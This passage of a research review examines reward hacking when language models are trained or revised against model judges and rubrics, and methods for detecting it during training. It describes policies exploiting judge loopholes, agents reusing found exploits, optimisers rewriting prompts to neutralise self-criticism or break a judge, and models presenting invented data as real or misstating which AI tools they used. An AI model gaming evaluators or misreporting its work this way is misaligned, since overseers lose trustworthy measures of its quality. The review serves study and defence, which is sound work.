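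A test of bias strength makes the explanation less certain. The researchers repeated two of the settings with a smaller and a larger bonus.

| Bias | Bonus | Odds ratio | Onset | Steps taken to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical, HealthBench | 0.3 | 0.79 | 133 | 29 (from 20% to 60%) |
| Lexical, HealthBench | 0.5 | 0.91 | 91 | 18 (from 20% to 60%) |
| Lexical, HealthBench | 1.0 | 0.87 | 70 | 20 (from 20% to 60%) |
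| Format, VerInstruct | 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 140 (from 20% to 30%) |
| Format, VerInstruct | 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 140 (from 20% to 30%) |
| Format, VerInstruct | 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 143 (from 20% to 30%) |

With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format bias has the higher odds ratio but takes hold more than 180 steps later. This contradicts the CHERRL researchers' conclusion that a lower odds ratio goes with a later onset at every bonus strength. Their test also left out self-praise, where the handicap was greatest and a larger bonus should have made the most difference. The researchers measured the odds ratio without manipulating it, so CHERRL shows that a planted bias causes divergence but not that the odds ratio determines its timing.

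How often the policy initially produces a feature probably also matters, since a bonus can't reinforce something that never appears. The researchers suggest this is why nothing happened in two settings: warm farewells are rare in instruction-following tasks, and rigid three-part structures are rare in medical answers. They didn't test this explanation.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, did test it, using flaws that real judges already have. In mathematics, a judge may compare an answer with a reference solution, and some judges accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as correct. Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the greatest exposure, which they define as

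exposure = share of responses that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge half the time earns about 5.1, so the model should learn it first, even though it fools the judge less often.

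To vary frequency independently of acceptance, they first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on its own correct answers, replacing some of them with 14 such patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares rotated between runs. The policy later exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the greatest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. Before this fine-tuning, 19 of 174,760 responses had shown any of the patterns, and three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment supports CHERRL's explanation for its two uneventful settings, although the tasks and patterns are very different.

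All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. When a judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). That is 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of them but only 0.7 if it accepts 65%. On a hard problem, where few honest attempts succeed, a meaningless answer that fools the judge therefore gets a much stronger push. (The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, which may account for some of the contrast.)

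The pattern that takes hold first doesn't always last. Lyu and colleagues also ran six tests with only two planted patterns, and in three of them the other pattern had displaced the first by step 300. As a pattern fills the group, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. Then only something the judge accepts more often can earn a positive advantage. Frequency matters most early in training, before the judge's acceptance rate becomes more important.

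### Why some biases spread slowly

In five of CHERRL's six diverging runs, the biased behaviour became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps of onset. The exception was the format bias. The researchers suspected that this pattern was hard for the policy to produce, so they asked the untrained model directly for each pattern 300 times. It produced the lexical pattern every time, the tone in 99% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%.

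The strength test seems to support them, because more than tripling the format bonus did not make the feature spread faster. But GRPO itself could produce that result. Suppose two of eight responses have the feature and all eight have the same clean score. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so those two get an advantage of 1.73 whether the bonus is 0.3 or 1.0. The size of the bonus matters only when the clean scores also differ.

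Difficulty may not fully explain this either. A model that can write the format two times in three on request could presumably use it in more than 30% of its answers. Perhaps a fixed three-part structure conflicts with the layouts that instruction-following prompts require, which would lower the clean score. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because it has only one slow pattern.

### Credit for content that isn't there

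CHERRL's biased judge rewards something a response contains, but judges also give credit for content that is missing. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon describe a patient with a stent who asks how often to go for checkups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The policy only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call it vacuous credit when a judge gives a high mark for a criterion even though the required information or action is entirely absent.

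To test how far credit depends on content, they had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each of 1,000 responses that had been successful in training. One version removed everything that satisfied a particular criterion but kept the general statements. The other, a control, removed general statements but kept the required content. Two judges then marked all the versions with the prompt used in training. The table gives the share of credits that remained after each edit.

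| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the content a criterion asks for lowered a response's score little more than deleting text irrelevant to that criterion. For a criterion worth 5 points, the average difference was 0.6 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 1.3 with GPT-5.4-mini. A policy therefore gains little reward from including the required content, particularly if it could use the space to address another criterion.

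The test used only responses that had already received credit, so these figures aren't the judges' overall error rates. If a response had received credit without containing the required content, there was nothing to delete. GPT-5.5 may also have left traces of that content in other responses, but such traces would have to be very common to explain a survival rate of 82%.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write two responses for each of 493 HealthBench criteria, one that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge, also a small model, should have reversed its verdict every time but did so in only 37.7% of pairs. Part of that shortfall is probably not due to the judge, because the model writing the responses probably failed to write some of them properly. When the researchers instead kept the response and reversed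 the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed as it should in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. A classifier could also predict the judge's verdicts better than chance from the criterion's wording alone, so some verdicts apparently depend more on that wording than on what the response contains.

Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench, once with each of the two judges. The training reward rose in both runs, while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. They also propose a training method that checks for evidence before giving credit.

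### How one false credit reverses an update

GRPO reinforces whatever scores above the group's average, so wrongly crediting one response affects every response in the group. Suppose the rubric for the stent question gives 4 points for asking where the patient lives, 3 for a typical checkup schedule and 3 for the warning signs that call for an earlier visit. The policy writes four responses, and the judge wrongly credits one of them with asking where the patient lives.

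| Response | Correct score | Advantage | Score with the false credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which country the patient lives in | 4 | +1.00 | 4 | −0.33 |
| Asks for the patient's location and explains why it matters | 4 | +1.00 | 4 | −0.33 |
| Remarks that guidelines vary by region and lists the warning signs | 3 | −1.00 | 7 | +1.67 |
| Gives a typical schedule | 3 | −1.00 | 3 | −1.00 |

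With correct verdicts, the average score is 3.5, and the update favours the two responses that ask the question. When the judge wrongly credits the response that only mentions regional differences, the average rises to 4.5. The scores of those two responses haven't changed, but they are now below the average, so training discourages both and strongly reinforces the wrongly credited one.

A false credit of w points in a group of n responses raises the average by w/n, so any response that was above the average by less than w/n falls below it. Here w/n is 1 point. In a group of 16 it would be a quarter of a point, so larger groups protect sound responses better, but the falsely credited response would still gain 3.75 of its 4 points relative to the average.

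*MetaRubric* argues that such reversals can happen but doesn't report how common they are. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, counted reversals in mathematics by scoring 24,998 groups of eight responses with four simple answer-checking programs and calculating the advantages under each. The two programs that differed most gave at least one response advantages of different signs in 0.83% of groups. The rate is probably much higher with rubrics, since Xin's programs agreed on the great majority of answers, whereas the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study disagreed with the panel on 17% of medical criteria.

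### From one verdict to a habit

A reversed update on one prompt does limited harm unless the policy generalises it to other prompts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied when this happens. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The intended reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, but the grader's verdict determined the actual reward.

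One of their graders made errors with no pattern. It accepted a wrong answer whenever an arbitrary code calculated from the question and answer fell within a fixed 35% of values. After training, it accepted between 83% and 85% of the policies' wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% or 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policies had memorised which wrong answers to the training questions the grader accepted.

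Errors about a whole kind of question had a far wider effect. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 8-billion-parameter model could already answer all 12. Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts on the training answers and changed only the verdicts for those 12 questions by hand. When the grader accepted the answers to all 12, the trained model refused to answer 5% of new questions about the capitals of former states whose answers it had known before training. When the grader rejected them all, the model refused to answer 90%.

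Here the grader wrongly rejected good answers, whereas graders in the other experiments gave credit for bad ones. But the result helps explain why successful exploits are so often stylistic. A policy can add a stock phrase, self-praise or another paragraph to almost any answer, so what it learns on one prompt works on the next. When Yue and Vance had a grader reward long answers, the policies wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

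### Planted errors and natural ones

CHERRL's biases are simpler than a judge's own errors because the same yes-or-no feature earns the bonus on every prompt. Natural errors, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement, depend on both the criterion and the response, so the policy has no single phrase to learn. CHERRL also adds the bonus to the clean score, so the better of two self-praising responses still scores higher. Vacuous credit, by contrast, gives a response the points that real content should have earned, which removes the incentive to supply it. CHERRL may therefore make flaws easier to discover than they usually are, but less harmful once the policy has found them.

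The clean score is itself a model's judgement. Two of the researchers scored responses from 24 randomly chosen steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors in the clean score don't affect the gap used to date the onset, because that gap consists entirely of the bonus. But if the clean judge also overrates self-praise, the clean score understates the damage. The losses on IFBench are more reliable because software checks whether a response follows its instructions.

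In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an exact checker for arithmetic. Random errors only delayed learning, as did rejecting correct answers written in one notation. Systematically crediting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, by about step 50 it accepted nearly all of the model's wrong answers. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from, and its accuracy stalled below the level it reached with a perfect checker.

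In two other experiments, the checker accepted any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it and went on reasoning mostly correctly, so accuracy rose and then levelled off. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write something resembling a program and then invent its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checkers differed only in the word they accepted, but rewarding "python" also led the policy to a harmful way of answering. Egashira and colleagues conclude that a checker's initial error rate doesn't predict how training will end. They could measure the damage exactly only because the tasks were arithmetic problems with known answers, which are the kind that least need a rubric.

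## Does repeated revision without training cause the same divergence?

Repeated revision can raise a proxy score while quality stalls or falls, even though the model's parameters stay the same. A model's output depends on its prompt as well as its parameters. When a judge comments on a draft, the comments become part of the next prompt, so the model is more likely to write a draft that addresses them. Repeating this step moves the text towards whatever the judge rates highly, which makes the loop a form of optimisation.

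In best-of-n, the judge only ranks drafts that the model wrote without feedback. In a refinement loop, the judge also gives feedback on how to raise the score, so a few rounds can produce text that the model would almost never write without that feedback. Best-of-n also keeps the highest-scoring draft, whereas a simple loop keeps the latest one even if its score is lower.

Training changes the model's answers to every later prompt, but the effects of a refinement loop usually end with the conversation. Prompt optimisation lies between the two because it repeatedly rewrites a model's standing instructions to raise a score, then reuses them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of answers, rather than the single answer that a misleading explanation from one refinement loop may affect.

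### Essays that improved mainly in their judge's view

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's scores for repeatedly revised essays with scores from people who used the same rubric. The study began with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of the model gave each essay comments and scores from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and overall quality. A second copy revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. Three human graders scored each version, and no grader saw two versions from the same revision sequence.

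With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off well above the human scores, which fell at the last revision. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores were rising by the end. For GPT-3.5, both sets of scores kept improving only on the conventions criterion. On the others, human scores levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few.

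One of the published essays describes a student learning to lead a choral speaking team, and ends with a joking aside that the team came in the top three. The judge asked for more reflection on how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. The reviser changed some wording and added two sentences after the joke, saying that the experience had shaped the student's understanding of leadership and influenced their leadership style. The depth score rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the reviser returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered its details score from 9 to 7, so some changes in score were noise.

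Another copy of the model, with the same judging instructions but no access to the dialogue, gave scores close to the human ones. The dialogue therefore probably distorted the judge's scores, perhaps because it showed that the reviser had followed the judge's advice. Pan, He and colleagues suggest that the reviser and the judge, being the same model, move towards text that both misjudge, but the copy without the dialogue should then have misjudged that text too.

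The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds the reviser and the judge could see. The judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores when both roles saw one round, and diverged further when both saw three. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Seeing the same rounds therefore seems to have mattered more than seeing more of them, though with 23 essays per setting the experiment could have missed a modest gap.

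*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan and colleagues, 2024) found a different kind of harm when a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement. According to Pan, He and colleagues' summary of the study, the tweets also became more toxic, as measured with simulated people.

The divergence in the essay study came from judge error, while in the tweet study it came from an objective that, like an incomplete rubric, left something out, in this case toxicity. A judge without the history might have prevented the error in the essay study, but it would still have ignored toxicity in the tweet study.

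### Rubric-guided revision with current models

A recent test of ordinary rubric-guided revision found little divergence, although current models still exploit flawed feedback. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) used seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The study paired each model as writer with every model as grader, including itself, and ran each pair three times. In each run, the writer chose a dataset, analysed it and wrote a short paper. Software ran the code, and the grader gave scores and comments on 26 criteria. The writer then revised the project twice, starting a new session each time. The grader saw only the current version.

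The average score from the loop's own grader rose from 59% to 76%. When the six models other than the writer graded the same projects, the average rose from 58% to 73%, so most of the gain remained. Those six usually included the loop's grader, so the gain without that grader was probably a little smaller. No people graded these projects, and the model graders may share some errors.

On average, models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other graders did, but the gap varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own work 37 points higher than the others did, while Opus 5.5 scored its own 7 points lower. Models that gave themselves high scores also tended to give everyone else high scores, so the gap isn't purely self-preference.

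Alexander also tested whether the feedback caused the improvement. In one comparison, the writers had the same revision rounds without feedback. In another, they had the full allowance of time and tool use in a single session. The table gives average scores from the six models other than the writer.

| Writer | First version | Revised without feedback | Revised with feedback | One long session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
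| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77% | 78% | 87% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63% | 81% | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% | 8% | 45% | 0% |
| All seven models | 58% | 65% | 73% | 63% |

For GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek, a longer session helped almost as much as feedback did. Haiku benefited most from feedback because 15 of its 21 first versions scored zero for presenting invented data as real, and the graders pointed this out. But seven of its final versions still had data values typed into the code, which could be the same fault in a less obvious form.

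A high score did not mean that a project was correct. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that scored 95%. Invented data lowered the score to 14%, but a wrong headline result lowered it only to 92%. Removing an adjustment that the paper still described as part of the statistical model lowered the score to 90%. A revision loop with these graders gives the writer little reason to correct faults like the last two.

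The graders also rewarded false statements about the use of AI. One criterion requires the paper to state which AI tools the author used. All 21 of DeepSeek's final papers named Anthropic, and none named DeepSeek, yet its average score on this criterion rose from 81% to 100%. The graders could not check whether the statements were true, only whether the papers included them.

### Patent drafts and a professional's opinion

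Model judges can also be much less reliable on some criteria than on others. In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol draft patents and revise them over several rounds, while a separate judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five qualities. When the model did little reasoning before each draft, its average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with the judge's comments and to 6.33 without them. Revision without comments therefore produced about 70% as large a gain. Scores tended to level off without comments but kept rising through the fourth round with them.

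A patent attorney independently scored 22 drafts, and the judge's scores were on average 1.85 points higher than the attorney's. The correlation between the two was 0.83 for figures but only 0.10 for the strength of the patent's claims and 0.04 for how well the application would withstand examination, so raising the judge's score on those last two qualities may achieve little. These correlations are uncertain because they come from only one attorney and 22 drafts, but Koike-Akino and colleagues also warn against treating a higher judge score as a professional improvement.

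### When the feedback has a flaw to exploit

Wrong feedback can make a model abandon a correct answer. *COBALT* (2026) tested this by giving models incorrect tests as feedback on programs they were revising. Even the latest models at the time showed considerable reward hacking.

An exploit can also persist without training if an agent remembers earlier attempts. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of games with an exploit and kept their history from one game to the next. GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find the exploit, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Two other models never used the exploit.

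Prompt optimisation makes an exploit last even longer, because the instructions also apply to new tasks. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studies a method called GEPA. One model carries out tasks under some instructions, and another reads the responses and their rewards and proposes new instructions. If the new instructions raise the average reward on the same tasks, GEPA tests them on further tasks and adds them to a pool of candidates for later revision.

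In one of their tasks, the model had to link words through common phrases and then list possible flaws in its answer. A judge read both the answer and the list, so admitting a flaw could lower the score. The optimiser often produced instructions to avoid or neutralise this self-criticism. Across three tasks, optimisation generally raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward. However, the researchers chose tasks with known exploits, and in these runs they told the optimiser to look for exploits. The results show that prompt optimisation can cause reward hacking, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

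*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports failures from optimisation loops in commercial use, including the prompt mentioned earlier that copied a judge's vocabulary. In another case, an optimiser rewriting a judge's instructions to match reference ratings of software replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could not read the judge's replies, so it entered a default rating of 3 out of 5. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop therefore selected the broken prompt. In a third case, a data error labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from its instructions to agree with the label.

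### Choosing a judge for the loop

The essay experiment supports using a fresh judge that sees the rubric and the current draft but not the dialogue. The evidence is indirect, because the copy without the history scored essays revised for a different judge. If that copy's comments had guided the revisions, the reviser might have found ways to fool it too. Alexander's graders did guide revision without seeing the history, and most of the gains held up, but that experiment had no comparison group whose graders saw the history.

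Even one earlier score can affect a judge's rating of an unchanged text. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and gave a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4. Seven models gave lower ratings with the note, by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. In a narrower test, neither a warning to ignore the note nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. Because every earlier score was low, the experiment doesn't explain why the essay judge became too generous.

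Starting a new session seems most useful when a model reviews something more than once. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing for Claude Opus 4.6 to find. Each review received an F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the review in a new session. All the methods missed most of the errors.

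A judge from a different model family may also help. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones and did not significantly improve accuracy. The only significant gain came from a reviewer from another family. Self-review needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for that reviewer. Self-review did little damage mainly because the answering model kept its correct answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. It switched to a wrong answer after the other three.

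Judges from different model families can still make the same mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model to produce mathematical answers that its own judge would accept. A panel of judges from three families, which all had to agree, accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Requiring the original judge to commit to its own answer first worked far better, reducing its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. This precaution suits refinement loops for tasks with a definite answer, but not for essays, which can have many good versions.

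### Limiting revision and checking the result

Two or three rounds are a sensible default, because later revisions usually add less and can do harm. In Alexander's experiment, the first revision added 13 points on average and the second added 5. About half of the score changes after the second revision were smaller than the variation in the same grader's repeated marks for one project. Of the 294 revisions, 26 broke a project that had run before, nearly always because the writer ran out of time or tool calls. In the creative writing experiments of *LLM Review* (2026), judge scores for concepts and logic rose slightly until the fourth round and then fell.

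The loop should also keep its earlier drafts and replace one only when the new version is clearly better. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) stops when its judge no longer prefers the latest revision. With this check, the fifth revision beat the second in 81% of comparisons, compared with 33% without it. Model judges made those comparisons, so the result doesn't show that the check would catch text that fools model judges in general.

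Another option is to stop when the text hardly changes. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times each with no judge. They counted a text as stable when two successive revisions each changed less than 2% of it by edit distance and its word count by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts met this test, usually within a few rounds. But a stable text may still be bad, and a judge that keeps asking for changes may prevent the text from becoming stable.

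Checks outside the judge can catch failures that another model's review would miss. In Wahi's loops, simple software tests can reject a proposed prompt even if the reviewing model approves it, for example when the prompt changes the required output format. The loops also hide some cases from the optimiser. In the largest set, an optimised prompt raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones, which suggests that the optimiser had not simply memorised the visible cases. However, a prompt that exploits the judge could raise both pass rates.

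People can also read an optimised prompt and delete instructions that exploit the score. Biddulph and Carroll told a model which exploit to remove and had it edit the prompts. The edits lowered the proxy reward but raised the true reward and reduced hacking. An exploit that nobody has identified is harder to delete, because a readable instruction can have effects that its wording doesn't reveal.

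## How can divergence be detected while optimisation is under way?

People have to notice that something has gone wrong before they can stop a training run in time or delete an exploit from a prompt. The proxy score keeps rising whether or not something has gone wrong, so it can't be used to detect the problem. In all four runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at the last test or the one before it, but in the two runs with a weak judge, the panel's score had peaked around the middle of training.

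A detector therefore needs information from another source, such as a second judge, the policy's own probabilities, the text of the responses or a person's opinion. That source largely determines which faults the detector can find.

### Grading the answers again

The most direct method is to save the policy at intervals and have a stronger judge grade its answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of frontier models grade answers to 300 prompts every 25 steps. Over the 475 steps of the medical run with the weak judge, this required 19 tests and 17,100 gradings, each covering a whole rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares two judges every 20 steps and looks for a growing gap between their scores, since a fixed bias in either judge would produce a constant gap.

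Comparing judges in this way detects only judge error. If answers grow to five times their length and make their advice hard to find, but the rubric has no criterion for length or clarity, even perfect judges won't lower the score, and the comparison won't reveal the problem.

Judges without the detailed rubric can notice such a change. GPT-5.4 compared the policy with the untrained model at successive stages of all four runs, without the rubric. The policy stayed ahead on completeness, but in every run it fell behind on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. Even the policy that did best, in science with the strong judge, won only 37.6% of the overall comparisons. A team watching these figures would have seen a problem that the rubric score never showed. However, a different judge might have disagreed, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna did about science answers. People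 can find either fault, but they are slow. The experts who compared research plans for Goel and colleagues spent 225 hours on it.

Requiring the judge to quote its evidence is a check for judge error that takes fewer resources. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed its responses satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. The judge could still give those responses high scores. In the regrading, a judge has to quote the text that shows each criterion is met. The criterion loses its credit if the quotation is missing, is only a heading, or asks for an answer without giving one. This should catch empty claims, but it may miss the most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, where the answer contains only one of two required elements, because the judge can accurately quote the element that is present. It also can't reveal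 anything the rubric omits, because the criteria and weights stay the same.

### Looking inside the rubric's score

Some faults in a rubric show up in verdicts that the training judge has already given. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort the criteria for chat prompts into five groups: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. They plotted each group's score during training and found that the total kept rising while the communication style score stayed flat.

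Good answers tend to score well on several groups of criteria at once, so a general improvement can hide a decline in one group. Xia and colleagues therefore used regression to predict each group's score from the scores of the groups before it in a fixed order, and kept only the part of the score that the regression did not predict. By this measure, communication style clearly fell, and so did factual reliability. The responses behind the fall listed irrelevant or redundant content. Scores on the conciseness criteria alone, which made up a third of the weight on communication style, also declined steadily.

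This method takes almost no extra work because it needs no new verdicts, but it can only find qualities that the rubric mentions and gives too little weight. The warning may also be weak. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, satisfaction of the fault criteria barely fell, although the answers became far less concise.

To look for qualities the rubric omits entirely, Xia and colleagues also took the score from a general reward model and removed the part that the rubric's groups could predict. They used the remainder as an extra training reward, but a team could also monitor it. If the remainder fell while the rubric score rose, the policy might be losing something the rubric doesn't cover. It might equally be moving away from the reward model's own biases, so a team could use the signal to decide where to look, but not to determine what is wrong.

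Designers can also find faults in a rubric by attacking it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses questions that can't be answered from the supplied evidence, so an honest response has to say that the evidence is insufficient. In one case, an attacking model gave a definite probability of 0.0%, and its response scored 64 points more than the honest one under a generated rubric. A program can confirm that such an answer contradicts the evidence, without relying on another judge's taste. Designers can run this test before training starts, but it only covers the kinds of dishonesty that the attacking model produces.

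### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no judge. It compares how the policy answers a prompt alone with how it answers when its instructions include the rubric. If the policy is learning to do what the rubric describes, the two should become more alike during training.

At each test, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and draw ten responses to each of 300 prompts. The policy then calculates how probable each response is with the rubric present and with it removed. The self-internalisation gap is

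Δ = average of [ℓ(response | prompt) − ℓ(response | prompt and rubric)],

where ℓ is the response's log-probability divided by its number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Dividing by length stops long responses from dominating the average.

Suppose the responses have an average log-probability of −0.50 per token with the rubric and −0.90 without it. The gap is −0.40, so a typical token is about 1.5 times as probable when the policy can see the rubric. If training raises the figure without the rubric to −0.70, the gap narrows to −0.20 and the ratio falls to about 1.2. If the gap later widens, the policy has started to move away from the answers it would write if it could see the rubric.

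Apart from the division by length, −Δ estimates a KL divergence. It measures how far the current policy's answers with the rubric are from its answers without it, not how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

The gap is useful only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with a weak judge. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. During training, the score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, while the score without it never rose above 0.38. In science, the score with the rubric stayed between 0.65 and 0.69. The policy was therefore moving towards a fairly steady target in both runs.

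Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. These figures overstate the agreement, because both measures rise early in training and any two rising series will be correlated. A better test is whether the gap can be used to choose when to stop, and in every run it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The gap stopped closing partway through with the weak judges but kept closing until the end with the strong ones.

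The researchers repeated the medical run with larger policies, again using the weak judge.

| Policy size | Peak of the gap | Peak of the panel's score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | step 250 | step 250 |
| 14 billion | step 200 | step 200 |
| 32 billion | step 325 | step 400 |

Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, while choosing the version that the training judge rated highest would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The gap was clearly the better guide, though the difference was small. A peak is also easier to identify afterwards than during training, when a team has to decide whether a small decline is real or noise.

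Longer answers don't explain why the gap closed. In medicine, responses became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. If length alone had closed the gap, it should have closed more with the weak judge, but it stopped closing with that judge.

A signal built from the rubric might, in principle, reveal a little of what the rubric omits. The instructions also call for truthfulness and the best possible answer, so the answers written with the rubric partly reflect the policy's own idea of quality. If those answers stayed concise while its ordinary answers became padded, the gap could widen. But in the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though the panel without the rubric preferred the untrained model. A policy that follows an incomplete rubric more and more closely will look like a success by this measure. The panel scores used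 to validate the gap came from the same rubrics, so they couldn't have exposed the problem.

### Reading the training log

An exploit must appear in the policy's responses, which training logs usually keep. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces RHDA, an agent that searches the logs for the onset of reward hacking. The researchers tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which a planted bias had taken hold, so they had a reference date for each onset.

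RHDA can see the training step, the prompt, the response, the rubric and the total score. It can't see the clean score, the bonus or the name of the planted bias. It has tools for reading samples, counting patterns, running its own Python code and keeping track of hypotheses. Its search goes from coarse to fine:

1. Compare responses from early and late in training, and look for a change that might be earning reward.
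2. Count how often the suspected pattern appears at widely spaced steps.
3. Find the interval in which it becomes common, and sample more densely there.
4. Check high-scoring responses from that interval, then report a step with evidence, or report nothing if no hypothesis survives.

In one HealthBench run, for example, RHDA found that responses from late in the run tended to end by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more. It counted the phrase at several steps, narrowed the search and placed the onset at step 91, the same step as the reference onset.

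The researchers compared RHDA with a simpler monitor that used the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus. The monitor read three responses, with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and judged each step separately. The table gives the average date from repeated trials.

| Run | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
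| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |
| Total error in steps | | 120 | 217 over three runs |

The format bias accounts for 82 of the 120 steps in RHDA's total error, and it spread so gradually that its reference range covers 142 steps. The monitor missed all three HealthBench runs. A second version that also received the scores missed the same three and was less accurate on the others. A friendly closing line looks harmless in any single response, so a reader has reason to suspect it only after seeing that it was rare at step 50 and common at step 150.

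The search procedure seems to matter more than the strength of the model. Claude Code, a general programming agent, had a total error of 198 steps with the same Qwen model and 274 with Claude Opus. RHDA can also fail if it skips the middle of the log. In a development trial with another model, it compared only the beginning and end of a run and placed the onset at step 631 instead of step 116. A full search used about 1.7 million tokens and cost about five cents.

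RHDA was better at identifying when a change happened than what the change was. It labelled the warm farewells in one run "meta-commentary padding", and a version using a different model attributed self-praise to a formatting template. A person would still have to read the evidence before deciding what to fix.

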